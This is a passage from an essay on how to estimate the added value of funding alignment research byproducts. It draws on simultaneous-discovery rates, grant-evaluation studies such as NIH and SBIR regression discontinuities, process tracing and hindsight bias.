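Estimates from elsewhere are mostly lower. Clancy describes a 1966 survey in which Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians and scientists whether they had been "anticipated", or scooped. Of these, 63% had been scooped at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through their project, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. Another group of researchers identified 3,488 technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers took up. For 197 of these terms (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the term in the same year, although some of those papers may have had the same author.

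For patents, Clancy estimates that at most about 8% of inventions are reinvented over the following decade, or 0.8% a year. The estimate comes from applications that examiners rejected because an earlier patent covered the same invention, and Clancy hesitates to rely on it much. It leaves out inventors who searched, found the earlier patent and stopped, and it includes people who knew about the earlier patent and tried to get around it.

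When two teams make the same discovery, other scientists tend to share the credit by citing both papers side by side. The management scholar Michaël Bikard uses this habit to find simultaneous discoveries automatically. His doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (2013), identified 578 of them. *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) expanded the collection, which now has 10,927 pairs of papers. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* lists four measures of how alike the papers in each pair are: how often others cite them together, how similar their wording is, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back.

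The collection can't be used to estimate λ. As Clancy explains, the method only finds a pair if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers with accessible text cite both, so it misses obscure results and rivals who never published. It also favours short gaps, since a paper published ten years after another on the same discovery would rarely share the credit. The pairs cover less than 0.1% of the 29 million papers in PubMed, the medical database Bikard searched, but nobody knows how many of the others could have qualified.

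Bikard's similarity measures respond to an old dispute about what counts as the same discovery. The economists Jacob Schmookler and Don Patinkin both questioned how alike two ideas have to be, and INSEAD Knowledge says critics "pilloried" Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about it. Ogburn and Thomas list five claimants for the steamboat, but the five boats were not interchangeable. Two protein structures can be nearly identical, but Hill and Stein point out that two economists studying the same minimum-wage question may use such different methods that neither has scooped the other. Most alignment byproducts are more like the economics papers. Two software libraries might prove the same theorems using incompatible definitions, and a second map of a mouse brain might leave out the circuits that the first was made to show. An evaluator who counts the second version as a full replacement will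 set λ too high.

### When rivals could not read each other's work

Publishing a discovery usually prevents us from seeing whether others would have made it independently, because people stop looking for what they can read. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%, according to research that Clancy cites. Wars and censorship slow the spread of discoveries, which gives others more time to make them independently.

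The First World War split science into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from each side, and Clancy reports that the two sides' subjects grew less similar every year until the war ended. If each discovery had been inevitable, the two camps should have kept producing much the same papers.

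Mathematicians in the Soviet Union and the United States spent decades in partial isolation from each other. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Diaconis had already consulted everyone in America who might have known the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. This is one anecdote, and he may have remembered it because it was unusual. Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematicians had no clear effect on the overall quality of American mathematics, perhaps because both sides had found the most important ideas or because those ideas had spread between the countries anyway. Still, a whole country of mathematicians can fail to find a result for 20 years, so we should be cautious about assuming that another logician would soon have proved a given theorem.

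### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

Some alignment researchers have looked for singletons. In 2019 Richard Ngo asked online which scientific advances were furthest ahead of their time, meaning they would have taken much longer without their discoverer. In 2024 John Wentworth asked for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He asked because he thought researchers who want their work to make a difference should learn from such cases, since a result that others were about to find adds little.

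Wentworth's first example was Claude Shannon's information theory. When Shannon published in 1948, the closest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist, was about 20 years old, and nobody seemed to have come much nearer to Shannon's central theorems. This suggests the arrival rate was low before 1948. It is weaker evidence about the years afterwards, when telephone and computer engineers would have had more and more reason to want such a theory.

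People disagreed more about general relativity. One person who answered Ngo had heard that without Einstein it might have taken until the 1970s. Another objected that David Hilbert finished only days behind Einstein. The first person admitted that the 1970s date was mostly hearsay, but replied that Hilbert was building on Einstein's proposals from 1907 and 1913 and so wasn't an independent rival. An alignment program's nearest competitor may likewise have got the problem from the program's early papers.

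Several people doubted that anyone can recognise a singleton at all. If a discovery is published and quickly accepted, nobody learns who else would have made it. The only good sign of a singleton is a long period of neglect. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and nobody else found them until several botanists did so independently around 1900. The arrival rate must have been low for most of those 34 years. But Mendel's early discovery made little difference, because biologists made almost no use of his paper during that time, and when they were ready for the laws, other people supplied them. Similarly, a speech-scrambling system that Alan Turing built in 1944 reportedly had no equal for more than a decade, but it had no influence because the British government never deployed it and kept it classified.

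The best evidence of a low arrival rate tends to come from discoveries that did little good at the time. Valuable singletons are hard to prove, but they aren't necessarily rare.

A long delay may also mean that nobody was interested. Morley's theorem, a fact about triangles that ancient geometers could have stated, went unnoticed for about 2,000 years. Morley may have found it centuries before anyone else would have, but a longer wait would have mattered to few people.

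Green fluorescent protein is a more encouraging example for byproducts. A biologist who wanted to know how jellyfish glow discovered it, apparently with no close rivals. Its best-known use came later, when several laboratories tried attaching it to other proteins at about the same time, so that they could watch those proteins under a microscope. Clancy argues that the most fragile discoveries are those that, like the protein, turn out to be important but didn't look it beforehand. Unplanned byproducts are often of this kind, whereas a faster microscope or a better proof checker has an obvious market from the start.

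### Arrival rates for crowded and small fields

| What the estimate describes | Implied λ |
|---|---|
| A US patent, using Clancy's upper estimate of reinvention | 0.008 |
| A research project in Hagstrom's survey, if it lasts one to two years | 0.01–0.03 |
| An average protein structure | 0.06–0.18 |
| A protein for which a rival has already collected data | about 0.5 |
| A protein for which a rival has already finished | about 2.8 |

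For a byproduct that many people want, in a field with hundreds of capable teams, a rate of 0.1 to 1 a year seems reasonable. The low end is about the average for structural biology, where Hill and Stein found email addresses for almost 9,000 lead authors over six years. Clancy also assumes, for illustration, a 10% chance each year that someone finds an important idea, which would leave a 12% chance that nobody had found it after 20 years. A rate above 1 needs evidence that a particular rival had nearly finished.

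Choosing a range for a field of a few dozen people is harder, because nobody has measured the rate in one. The number of researchers matters less than the number per question. If 30 researchers outside the program each solve one problem a year, chosen at random from 300, the rate for any one problem is 0.1 a year. With 3,000 problems, it is 0.01. Structural biologists can all consult the same catalogue of known proteins, but people in a small, young field often invent their own questions, so two of them are less likely to choose the same one. A range of 0.01 to 0.1 is therefore a fair starting point, though the true rate could be lower. The top of the range suits the field's most famous open problem, or a question that economists or computer scientists have their own reasons to ask. For example, game theorists reached the idea of program equilibrium more than once.

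In a small field, the answer also depends on what an evaluator imagines removing. Removing a program that employs or funds half of the researchers would roughly halve the arrival rate of discoveries. Removing all interest in alignment would also remove most of the other researchers, leaving only people outside the field.

Merton (1963) believed that most discoveries are multiples, but in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* he warned funders against treating every second attempt at a problem as waste. A list of people who solved a problem doesn't show how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many attempts it takes to make a solution likely. If funders pay for only one, a discovery that once looked inevitable may not happen. Merton added that a second discovery can be useful even when the first is in print, because scientists often overlook new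 results. A program that rediscovers a forgotten theorem and gets people to use it has added something, although a historian would call the theorem a multiple.

At the 3% discount rate used earlier, a program would deserve credit for 3% to 23% of the gross value of a byproduct that stays useful if the field is crowded, and 23% to 75% if the field is small.

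## What controlled comparisons of research funding show

Arrival rates describe how often rivals appear across a whole field. A funder can also estimate what its own money changed by comparing teams that received grants with similar teams that did not. Advocates of public research often offer success stories instead. Dyevre (2024) mentions two American ones, the Department of Energy's work on lithium-iron batteries in the 1970s and today's vertical farms, which build on methods NASA developed to grow plants in space. Dyevre adds that many people see such stories as "cherry-picked examples". Even a fair sample of successes would lack a comparison group of teams that went without the money.

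Comparing all the winners with all the losers isn't good enough either. Funders try to pick the strongest proposals, so winners would probably have done better than losers even if nobody had received a grant.

### Applicants on either side of the line

A regression discontinuity design deals with this by comparing applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost. Suppose reviewers score proposals out of 100 and the money runs out at 70. A team that scored 71 is probably much like a team that scored 69, but only the first gets a grant. If results jump at the line, the grant is the most likely cause. With Y for a result such as the number of papers, s for the score and c for the cutoff:

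Effect at the line = lim(s↓c) E[Y | s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | s]

Few applicants score exactly at the cutoff, so economists fit a trend to the results on each side and measure the gap between the two trends at the cutoff. The method fails if officials can push a favoured applicant over the cutoff, or if something besides the grant changes there. It also measures the effect only for borderline applicants. A team that scored 95 may have had three other donors ready to fund it, or an idea that no other donor would have funded, and the gap at 70 doesn't show which.

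The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this approach to study standard research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They followed successful and unsuccessful applicants from 1980 to 2000, and estimated that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

The effect is probably this small because many rejected applicants find money elsewhere. Suppose a funded project produces five papers, an unfunded project produces none, and four in five rejected applicants get an equivalent grant from another source. Rejected applicants then average four papers, and the measured effect is one paper. That is the right estimate of how much NIH's decision changed the applicant's output. It is too low as an estimate of the effect of research money, because most of the comparison group had money too. It is also too low as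 an estimate of the effect on science as a whole, because it leaves out the other work that funders can support when NIH pays for a project they would have funded.

Replacement funding can also change the work researchers do. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, economist Sabrina Howell's summary of her own research, reports that researchers at 22 American universities who lost federal funding became twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent and about half as likely to found a high-tech company. They also published less, especially basic research. Howell and four co-authors attribute part of this to a shift towards private funders, who have more reason to keep control of the results. A follow-up that recorded only whether researchers who lost funding stayed in research would miss these changes.

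### Grants to small energy companies

The US Small Business Innovation Research program gives companies a small first grant and lets the winners compete for a larger one. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used the department's confidential rankings of more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing where the cutoff would fall, so they had little chance to favour anyone near it.

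A first grant, worth up to $150,000, increased a company's later patents by about 250%, weighted by how often later patents cited them. It also raised employment by 19% and revenue by 15%. Venture capital gives a clearer idea of how much would have happened anyway. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014) found that a grant raised a company's chance of attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%. So about half of the borderline winners who attracted it would have done so without the grant.

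Santoleri et al. found that companies in a European scheme that received a mark of quality but no money did not improve their performance. This is evidence against the idea that grants help by advertising a company's quality, which Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, also considered unlikely.

The second grant, worth up to $1 million, seemed to double citation-weighted patents, but the effect lost statistical significance when Howell included companies that had won before. The grant had no detectable effect on jobs or revenue. There were too few applicants to compare those just above and below the award cutoff, so Howell compared all winners with all losers, which would tend to exaggerate the benefit. The first grant's effect on patents fell by 20% for each award a company had already won, and awards to frequent winners seemed to replace private investment those companies would otherwise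 have used.

Howell could not link a company's patents to the project it had proposed. A company might have carried out that project anyway and spent the grant on other work that produced the extra patents. The comparison therefore shows that the money changed what the company achieved, but not that the proposed project depended on it.

The terms of a grant matter too. Howell and three colleagues studied US Air Force competitions, some of which specified the desired technology in detail while others let companies propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made military adoption, patents and venture investment more likely, while winning a tightly specified one had no measurable effect on any of the three. Part of the gap arose because the open competitions attracted different companies, but open competitions still had better results among companies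 that entered both kinds. A moonshot that specifies every deliverable may likewise leave its teams little room to make things outsiders want.

### From the team to the field

These comparisons estimate what the funded team would have done anyway, but not whether another team would have done the same work. Suppose a grant raises a team's chance of releasing a dataset within five years from 20% to 80%, and there is a 70% chance that some other team will release an equivalent one in that time. The chance that users have a dataset then rises only from 76% to 94%. This increase is 18 percentage points rather than 60 because the grant can only make a difference to users in the 30% of cases in which no other team releases a dataset.

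The two answers can also differ in the other direction, because a funded team can help people outside it. If a losing team builds on the winner's results, the gap between them shrinks and the comparison understates how useful the grant was. The comparison overstates the grant's usefulness if the winner hires away the loser's engineers, since that widens the gap. To measure either effect, economists have to compare whole research areas.

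Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, did this for NIH. They divided its grants into 14,085 areas, each combining a disease, a scientific approach and a year. They looked at the 25 applications on either side of each NIH institute's funding line, where winning is nearly a matter of luck. If ten of these applications belong to one area, about five should succeed, so an area where seven succeed has received a windfall of two grants, or roughly $3.2 million at the average grant size. They then checked whether areas with windfalls led to more company patents.

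An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents, or about one for every two to three grants. The standard error was 1.37, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 5.3. A second method, which uses all changes in funding after adjusting for trends in each disease and each scientific field, gave 3.2 patents, with a much narrower interval of 2.5 to 4.0. This method relies on the stronger assumption that NIH did not steer money towards areas that were about to advance quickly.

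Both figures count all company patents related to an area, including those that don't cite NIH research. If public money had merely replaced company research, the total would not have risen. But the count can't show whether a particular patent would have appeared without the money, or a few years after the data end in 2012.

Funding of $10 million led to 1.4 patents for the disease it was meant for and, in a separate estimate, 2.2 for other diseases. Patents that academic scientists took out themselves seem to have made up only a small fraction of the effect, so a list of a program's own inventions would have missed most of it.

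In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) found something similar for the Department of Energy's small-business grants. Only some American states add their own money when a local company wins a federal award, so similar technologies receive different amounts for reasons unrelated to their promise. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* describes an earlier version of the research, in which Myers and Lanahan matched the wording of the department's grant topics to classes of patents so that they could count inventions by people who had never cited a recipient. For every patent by a recipient, other people who benefited from the work produced three. About 60% of those spillovers occurred in the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the grants had targeted.

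Counting only recipients' patents would capture a quarter of the total, and mistaking the other inventors for independent rivals would make the estimate of λ too high.

### Crowding in and crowding out

Public research can also change how much private companies spend on research. Companies are likely to spend less (crowding out) when the public work needs scarce specialists, because a government that hires them leaves fewer for everyone else. Companies may spend more (crowding in) when public money pays for a laboratory that also serves private projects, when they learn from the public work, or when they could not have borrowed enough to start on their own.

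*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examined military research in 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years. A simple correlation between public and private research spending would be misleading, because governments might subsidise industries that are already growing, or ones that are struggling. The paper instead used changes in each country's total defence research budget, which depends heavily on wars and elections, and divided each change among industries according to their usual shares. When American defence research rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for instance, aerospace stood to gain far more than textiles.

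A 10% increase in public research funding led companies to spend about 5% more of their own money on research the following year. The estimated elasticity was 0.518 with a standard error of 0.204, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.92. Full crowding out would have made the elasticity negative. The estimate implies that each public dollar spent on American aerospace research in 2002 drew in about 64 cents of private money. Public funding also increased private spending in French data, and companies in the same industry abroad raised their spending.

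More spending does not guarantee more results. After 2001 American defence research grew by a third, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added only 0.005 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Many American states offer tax credits to angel investors, who back very young companies. Howell and four colleagues found that these credits increased the number of such investments by about 18% without any apparent rise in high-tech start-ups or jobs. Many of the deals would have happened anyway, and people just began to call them angel investments.

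Recent work broadly supports the view that public grants add something, though some of the comparisons are weaker. Cohen et al. (2026), in an overview of American small-business grants, credit the Department of Energy's awards with direct results and wider spillovers. They also report that National Science Foundation winners were more likely than a control group to patent, publish and attract private capital. Martinez suggests that government-funded innovation could bring twice the returns of fully private innovation. That estimate comes from correlations between patents and later economic growth, so it may partly reflect agencies' skill in choosing fields that would have grown anyway.

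Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, compared 10,603 companies, most funded by federal grants and the rest by venture capital. The two groups followed very different strategies, but the researchers warn that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the money from the choices of the companies that sought it. They urge evaluators to study "what gets invented" as well as who invents it. A grant can change which company makes a battery without changing whether anyone makes it.

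### How alignment moonshots differ

NIH applicants can also turn to charities, universities and companies. An agent-foundations group that loses its main donor may have only one or two others to ask, so a grant probably makes more difference to the team than the one extra publication Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH grants. Teams that map brains or build proof software are closer to the NIH case. Medical funders also want brain maps, and proof-software teams can seek funding from technology companies and computer science departments.

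These teams' specialists are scarce, so displacement lowers the effect on the field, and a comparison of funded and unfunded teams would miss that loss. Moretti and colleagues found crowding in, but they studied large industries, where companies can hire from a broad pool of engineers. Their finding gives little reason to expect a similar response in a field of a few dozen people.

Extreme outcomes make averages unreliable. Suppose one grant in 100 leads to a byproduct worth £100 million and each of the others leads to one worth £100,000, so that the true average is £1.1 million. An evaluator who studies 20 grants will see one of the following:

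| Large successes among 20 grants | Chance | Average the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | £0.1m |
| One | 17% | £5.1m |
| Two or more | 2% | £10.1m or more |

The estimates from many such studies are right on average, but any single estimate will probably be far too low, and if not, it will be several times too high. People tend to hear about the high estimates because a funder with a famous success has more reason to publish an evaluation.

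Funding can also be less decisive when funders hope for an extreme outcome. In Howell's research on angel investors, professionals gave less weight to a tax credit the more their returns depended on rare, very large successes. A donor who believes a project might prevent a catastrophe could be just as indifferent to a modest subsidy from someone else, and would then fund the project alone. This lowers the additionality of a small contribution to a project that already has a committed donor, but has little bearing on a project with no other donor.

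Many moonshot funders have no scoring cutoff that would let an evaluator compare applicants just above it with those just below. They invite a few teams or build a program around one director's idea. An evaluator who compares funded teams with whatever unfunded teams she can find will usually overstate the effect of funding, for the same reason Howell distrusted the result for the second grant. Even where there is a clear cutoff, the comparison mainly shows how funding affected the weakest successful applicants. A flagship project may depend less on the funder than those applicants do if other donors also admire it, or more if only this funder sees its value.

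Small samples make estimates much noisier but do not bias them. A randomised trial would need about 240 winners and 240 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 19%, the size of Howell's venture capital effect. A funder that makes 20 grants a year would take 12 years to reach 240 winners. A regression discontinuity design needs even more applicants, because it relies mostly on those near the funding cutoff.

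The choice of outcome measure also matters. Counting patents would understate what alignment researchers add, because they mostly release theorems and open-source software, and few apply for patents. It would be better to count outside use, such as papers from other fields that rely on a dataset or software projects that import a library.

For the team, the most important difference is probably that alignment research has few alternative funders, which makes an alignment grant more likely than a typical NIH grant to pay for work that would not have happened otherwise. The effect on the field is harder to judge. Myers and Lanahan found three outside patents for each recipient's patent, but they studied energy technologies that many companies were ready to copy and improve. No comparable group is ready to build on a theorem about idealised agents, though there might be one for a general-purpose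 proof tool.

### A design that a small funder could use

In Howell's experience, program administrators are "typically loath to run experiments". But a moonshot funder can arrange its grants so that someone can later check their effects, with little harm to the research.

Reviewers should score every proposal before anyone sets the cutoff, and the funder should keep the scores. Where scores are too close to rank proposals confidently, the funder can choose among them by lottery. With 40 applications and money for ten, it might fund the top five, draw five more from the next ten, and reject the other 25. The five winners and five losers of the draw differ only by chance. The funder loses little, since it had no strong preference among those ten.

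A funder that plans to support every team on its list can stagger the start dates. With 12 teams, it can draw lots for six to start in January and six to start a year later, and compare the two groups during that year. Howell has used staggered starts to evaluate other programs. The method suits effects that appear quickly, such as hiring or a first software release, but a year is too short to produce a brain map. Teams that know their money is coming may also put off work until it arrives, which would make the early grants look more effective than they are. The funder can ask teams whether they did this. It should not delay a project that would lose its staff by waiting.

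Before awarding a grant, the funder should write down what it expects to happen without it. For each likely byproduct, this baseline should describe what would count as an equivalent, name possible rivals, and give the chance that somebody else will produce it within one, three, five and ten years. Those chances supply the S(t) in the formula for added value. At least some of the forecasters should have no stake in the program, and all should know whether to imagine losing one grant, the whole program or all interest in alignment. Dating the forecast prevents people from deciding after a success that nobody else could have managed it.

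For a funded project, nobody can observe whether the forecast was right, because the program's own release may discourage rivals. For a rejected project, the world without the grant is the one that actually happens. The funder should therefore make the same forecasts for rejected proposals and follow both the team and the product:

| After the rejection | Would the team have done it anyway? | Would anyone else have done it? |
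|---|---|---|
| The same team finds other money and finishes | Yes | Unknown, since rivals may have held back |
| Another team produces an equivalent | Apparently not | Yes |
| Nobody produces it within ten years | No | Not within ten years |

The funder can use the application form to ask for permission to contact applicants later. A short questionnaire after one, three and five years would then provide most of the information it needs. The questions should cover who paid for the work, what changed in the plan, and where people went if the project ended. Teams that gave up are the least likely to reply, and if the funder hears only from teams that carried on, it will underestimate how much its grants matter. It should therefore pay people to respond and search public records for information on those who don't.

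Even a short list of rejected proposals can be informative. Suppose a funder follows 15 of them for three years and no other team produces an equivalent of any. With 95% confidence, the chance of an equivalent appearing in that time is below about 18%, or less than 0.07 arrivals a year for each proposal. This assumes the 15 are independent and equally likely to be matched by another team. It also assumes they resemble the funded projects, which they may not, because an idea that reviewers found dull is probably less attractive to other teams too. Proposals rejected only by lottery are a fairer guide, and several funders could pool theirs.

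## How to test a claim about a single byproduct

Most claims about alignment byproducts concern a single existing tool, dataset or theorem, and few funders have kept records that would supply a comparison group. An evaluator therefore has to reconstruct events from emails, budgets, software repositories and people's memories. Political scientists do the same when they study why a particular war or reform happened, and their methods also suit research tools.

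### Process tracing

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about a single case against dated documents and other traces. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in whether failing rules out the claim and whether passing confirms it.

Suppose an alignment program gave a small team a grant to write a checker that finds mistakes in formal specifications. The program's director says the team would not have built the checker without the grant.

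| Test | Evidence to look for | If the evaluator finds it | If she finds the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The team thanked the program warmly in its paper | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The team wrote the main code after the grant began | The claim survives, without confirmation | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | Before the award, the team's leader privately told staff to look for other jobs in case it fell through | The claim has strong support | The claim is somewhat weaker |
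| Doubly decisive | A university froze the grant for a year over an unrelated dispute, and work stopped | The claim holds and its rivals fail | The claim fails, because work went on without the money |

Even the frozen grant isn't conclusive, because the team might have found another funder if it hadn't expected the money to come back. Collier notes that doubly decisive tests are rare in social science. Investigators more often eliminate the other explanations one at a time, then collect several weak clues in favour of the one that remains.

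The same clue can also belong to different tests, depending on what the evaluator assumes. If the team's leader had sent that warning to the funder instead of the staff, it would have been part of a plea for money, and so only a straw-in-the-wind test.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier notes that more than one explanation can be true. The checker might have needed both an alignment grant and a chip company's wish for fewer faults. An evaluator who assumes that only one explanation can be true will wrongly dismiss the other.

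### Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis starts from the program's theory of change, the chain of steps by which its spending should lead to the result. According to Itad (2019), a British consultancy, John Mayne developed the method to assess public programs in Canada. Mayne's own guide, a 2008 brief for the agricultural research initiative ILAC, sets four conditions for inferring that a program contributed:

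- The theory is plausible, and at least some of the key people accept it.
- The program carried out its planned activities.
- The expected steps then happened.
- The evaluator has looked at other influences, and has either ruled them out or acknowledged their share.

Suppose the program also paid for workshops on the checker, expecting engineers to attend, adopt the software and catch mistakes earlier. What Mayne calls a minimalist analysis would confirm that the workshops took place and rely on the theory for the rest. A stronger analysis would show that the workshops influenced engineers to start using the checker, and the most demanding would look for fewer mistakes in finished products. Claims about spillovers often stop at the minimalist level, showing only that a grant paid for a library and assuming that libraries are generally useful.

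The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group recommends working out how the change happened before asking what role the program played. Following this advice, a checker would ask users why they adopted the byproduct before looking at the workshops. The group found that its evaluators had underused contribution analysis or applied it inconsistently.

Contribution analysis has a more basic limitation here, because a program can contribute to an outcome that would have happened anyway. For example, the workshops may really have persuaded engineers to adopt the checker, but a month before a software vendor's training course would have done so. The method is good for finding the links in the causal chain, but each link still needs a counterfactual baseline.

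### A procedure in seven steps

The following procedure combines the two methods. It works for a brain map, a proof library or a theorem as well as for the invented checker.

1. Define the byproduct narrowly. "Better verification tools" is too vague to test. "A free checker that finds contradictions in specifications of up to 10,000 lines" tells the evaluator what a rival would have had to match.
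2. Date its parts. Code repositories, preprints and grant applications usually carry dates. Collier suggests starting with a timeline, before deciding which tests to apply.
3. List who paid for each part, including salaries, computing and volunteers' unpaid time.
4. Find the rival teams and establish how far each had got. Abandoned prototypes and rejected grant applications matter as much as finished products. If a rival stopped, find out whether it did so because of the program.
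5. Ask which parts needed the program. Perhaps the checker's interface came from a student project and its parser from an older compiler, and only the search algorithm depended on the grant.
6. Write down what evidence would count against each hypothesis, and look equally hard for all of it. An evaluator who searches the program's archive for a month and the rivals' websites for an afternoon will tend to conclude that there were no rivals.
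7. Convert the findings into a range for λ, the independent arrival rate.

### From evidence to an arrival rate

Suppose the evaluator thinks two hypotheses about the checker are equally likely. Either a rival was close to building it (λ = 1), or hardly anyone else was interested (λ = 0.02). She then finds a prototype that another team built eight months before the program's release.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, advise investigators to imagine that each hypothesis is true and ask how surprising the evidence would then be. The evaluator thinks she would have a 60% chance of finding such a prototype if a rival was near. She puts the chance at 10% if nobody was close, because teams sometimes build demonstrations that they never mean to finish. The prototype is therefore six times likelier if a rival was near:

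Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1 × 6 = 6

Odds of six to one are a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. If the checker saves its users £10 million a year, like the software in the earlier examples, the discovery reduces its expected added value from £105 million to £37 million. The starting odds matter too:

| Chance of a near rival before the discovery | After it | Expected added value | Equivalent λ |
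|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | £73m | 0.11 |
| 50% | 86% | £37m | 0.24 |
| 75% | 95% | £20m | 0.48 |

The last column gives the single arrival rate that would produce the same added value. An evaluator unsure of her starting odds could reasonably report a λ of 0.1 to 0.5.

One prototype should not settle the matter. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of six is about 8 decibels, well short of the roughly 30 decibels (a ratio of 1,000) at which they suggest calling evidence decisive. They would also drop the four named tests, because evidence differs in strength, not in type. Collier agrees that nobody should apply the tests rigidly. The numbers are more useful for estimating λ, but the tests still help an evaluator decide what to look for.

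Further clues often overlap with earlier ones. Suppose an engineer from the rival team says in an interview that the team was a year from release, and that this statement, taken alone, is three times as likely if a rival was near. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 18 to one, or 95%. But the evaluator already knows about the prototype, and an engineer who had worked on it might well say this even if the team had no plan to finish. If the statement is only 1.5 times as likely once the prototype is taken into account, the odds are nine to one, or 90%.

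Finding nothing is also evidence, and it is stronger when the search was more likely to find whatever was there. TASO, a British organisation that evaluates university-access schemes, gives the example of feeling for change in a pocket. Feeling no coins is good evidence that there are none, because they would be hard to miss. If an evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a near rival's prototype and finds nothing, she should lower her probability of a near rival from 50% to about 31%. If a more thorough search raises the chance of finding a prototype to 95%, her probability of a near rival should fall to about 5%.

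Fairfield and Charman warn that any such numbers are partly arbitrary. The numbers may be mainly useful for showing where two evaluators disagree. For example, one may think abandoned prototypes are common and the other may think they are rare, and the two could then check who is right.

### Testimony from people with something to gain

Grantees and funders benefit from claiming credit, while rivals benefit from saying they were about to do the same thing. Even honest people can be wrong: structural biologists thought their risk of being scooped was nine times as high as it was.

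Fairfield and Charman propose treating the evidence as "source S stated X", not as X itself. Suppose the program's director says that nobody else was working on a checker. The director would have a 90% chance of saying so if it were true, and perhaps a 70% chance if a rival was near. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, which raises the probability that no rival was near from 50% to 56%. Now suppose the leader of the most plausible rival team says, against the leader's own interest, that the team had given up. If the leader had an 80% chance of saying so if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false, the same probability would rise from 50% to 89%.

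A statement made before the outcome was known is better still. If the rival promised a checker by 2025 in a grant application, the rival might have been exaggerating, but could not have been adjusting the story to fit the program's success.

### Why finished work looks inevitable

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people read about unfamiliar events and estimated the chances of several outcomes. Those who knew what had happened gave that outcome a higher probability, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

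FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this and two failures. The successful attempt, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Both failures also examined depressive symptoms, and they may be two reports of the same Brazilian data, so they shouldn't automatically count as separate failures.

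Paul Slovic and Fischhoff ran an experiment that is closer to the problem of judging research. People who knew the first result of a scientific study were more confident that it would recur than people who had only imagined that result. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 participants, though the difference was smaller, at 0.40 standard deviations.

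Patent law is an even closer comparison, because a court must decide whether an invention would have been obvious before anyone made it. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) found in experiments that hindsight distorted these judgements more than other legal decisions, and that jury instructions warning against the bias did not reduce it. Telling an expert to ignore what they know now is therefore unlikely to be enough.

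Experts may overestimate λ for a byproduct because, in hindsight, the finished tool looks like something anyone would have built. But Roese and Vohs (2012) note that hindsight bias also makes people fix on one causal explanation and neglect others, so someone who knows the program's history well may make the opposite mistake and decide that only the program could have built it.

Roese and Vohs report that considering other explanations can reduce hindsight bias, and Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues say in *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes* that several researchers have neutralised it by asking people to think of alternative outcomes. But asking for too many alternatives can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias, presumably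 because the difficulty of finding that many made the real outcome seem inevitable. An interviewer should therefore ask for only two alternatives.

An evaluator should preferably ask experts before they learn the outcome. If nobody collected dated forecasts when the program began, she can look for specialists in neighbouring fields who haven't heard of the byproduct. She would describe the problem and the tools available then, and ask how likely a solution was within one, three and five years. Including some projects that failed would keep the experts from guessing that every project she describes succeeded.

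### Acknowledgements, citations and motives

A grant number in a paper shows that the authors credit that grant with some support, but not what they would have done without it. Researchers often list every grant that paid for any of their time, including one that arrived when the work was nearly finished. If a paper lists four grants, four funders can report it as an output. As with Howell's energy companies, the money may also have made a different project possible.

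A missing grant number proves little, because the researcher may have learned the necessary skills on an earlier alignment grant. Citations are also ambiguous, since an author may cite a program's paper out of courtesy or use its ideas without citing it. They are more useful for checking whether a supposed rival worked independently or took the problem from the program's early papers. For software, an evaluator can sometimes run a direct test by removing the program's library and seeing what stops working.

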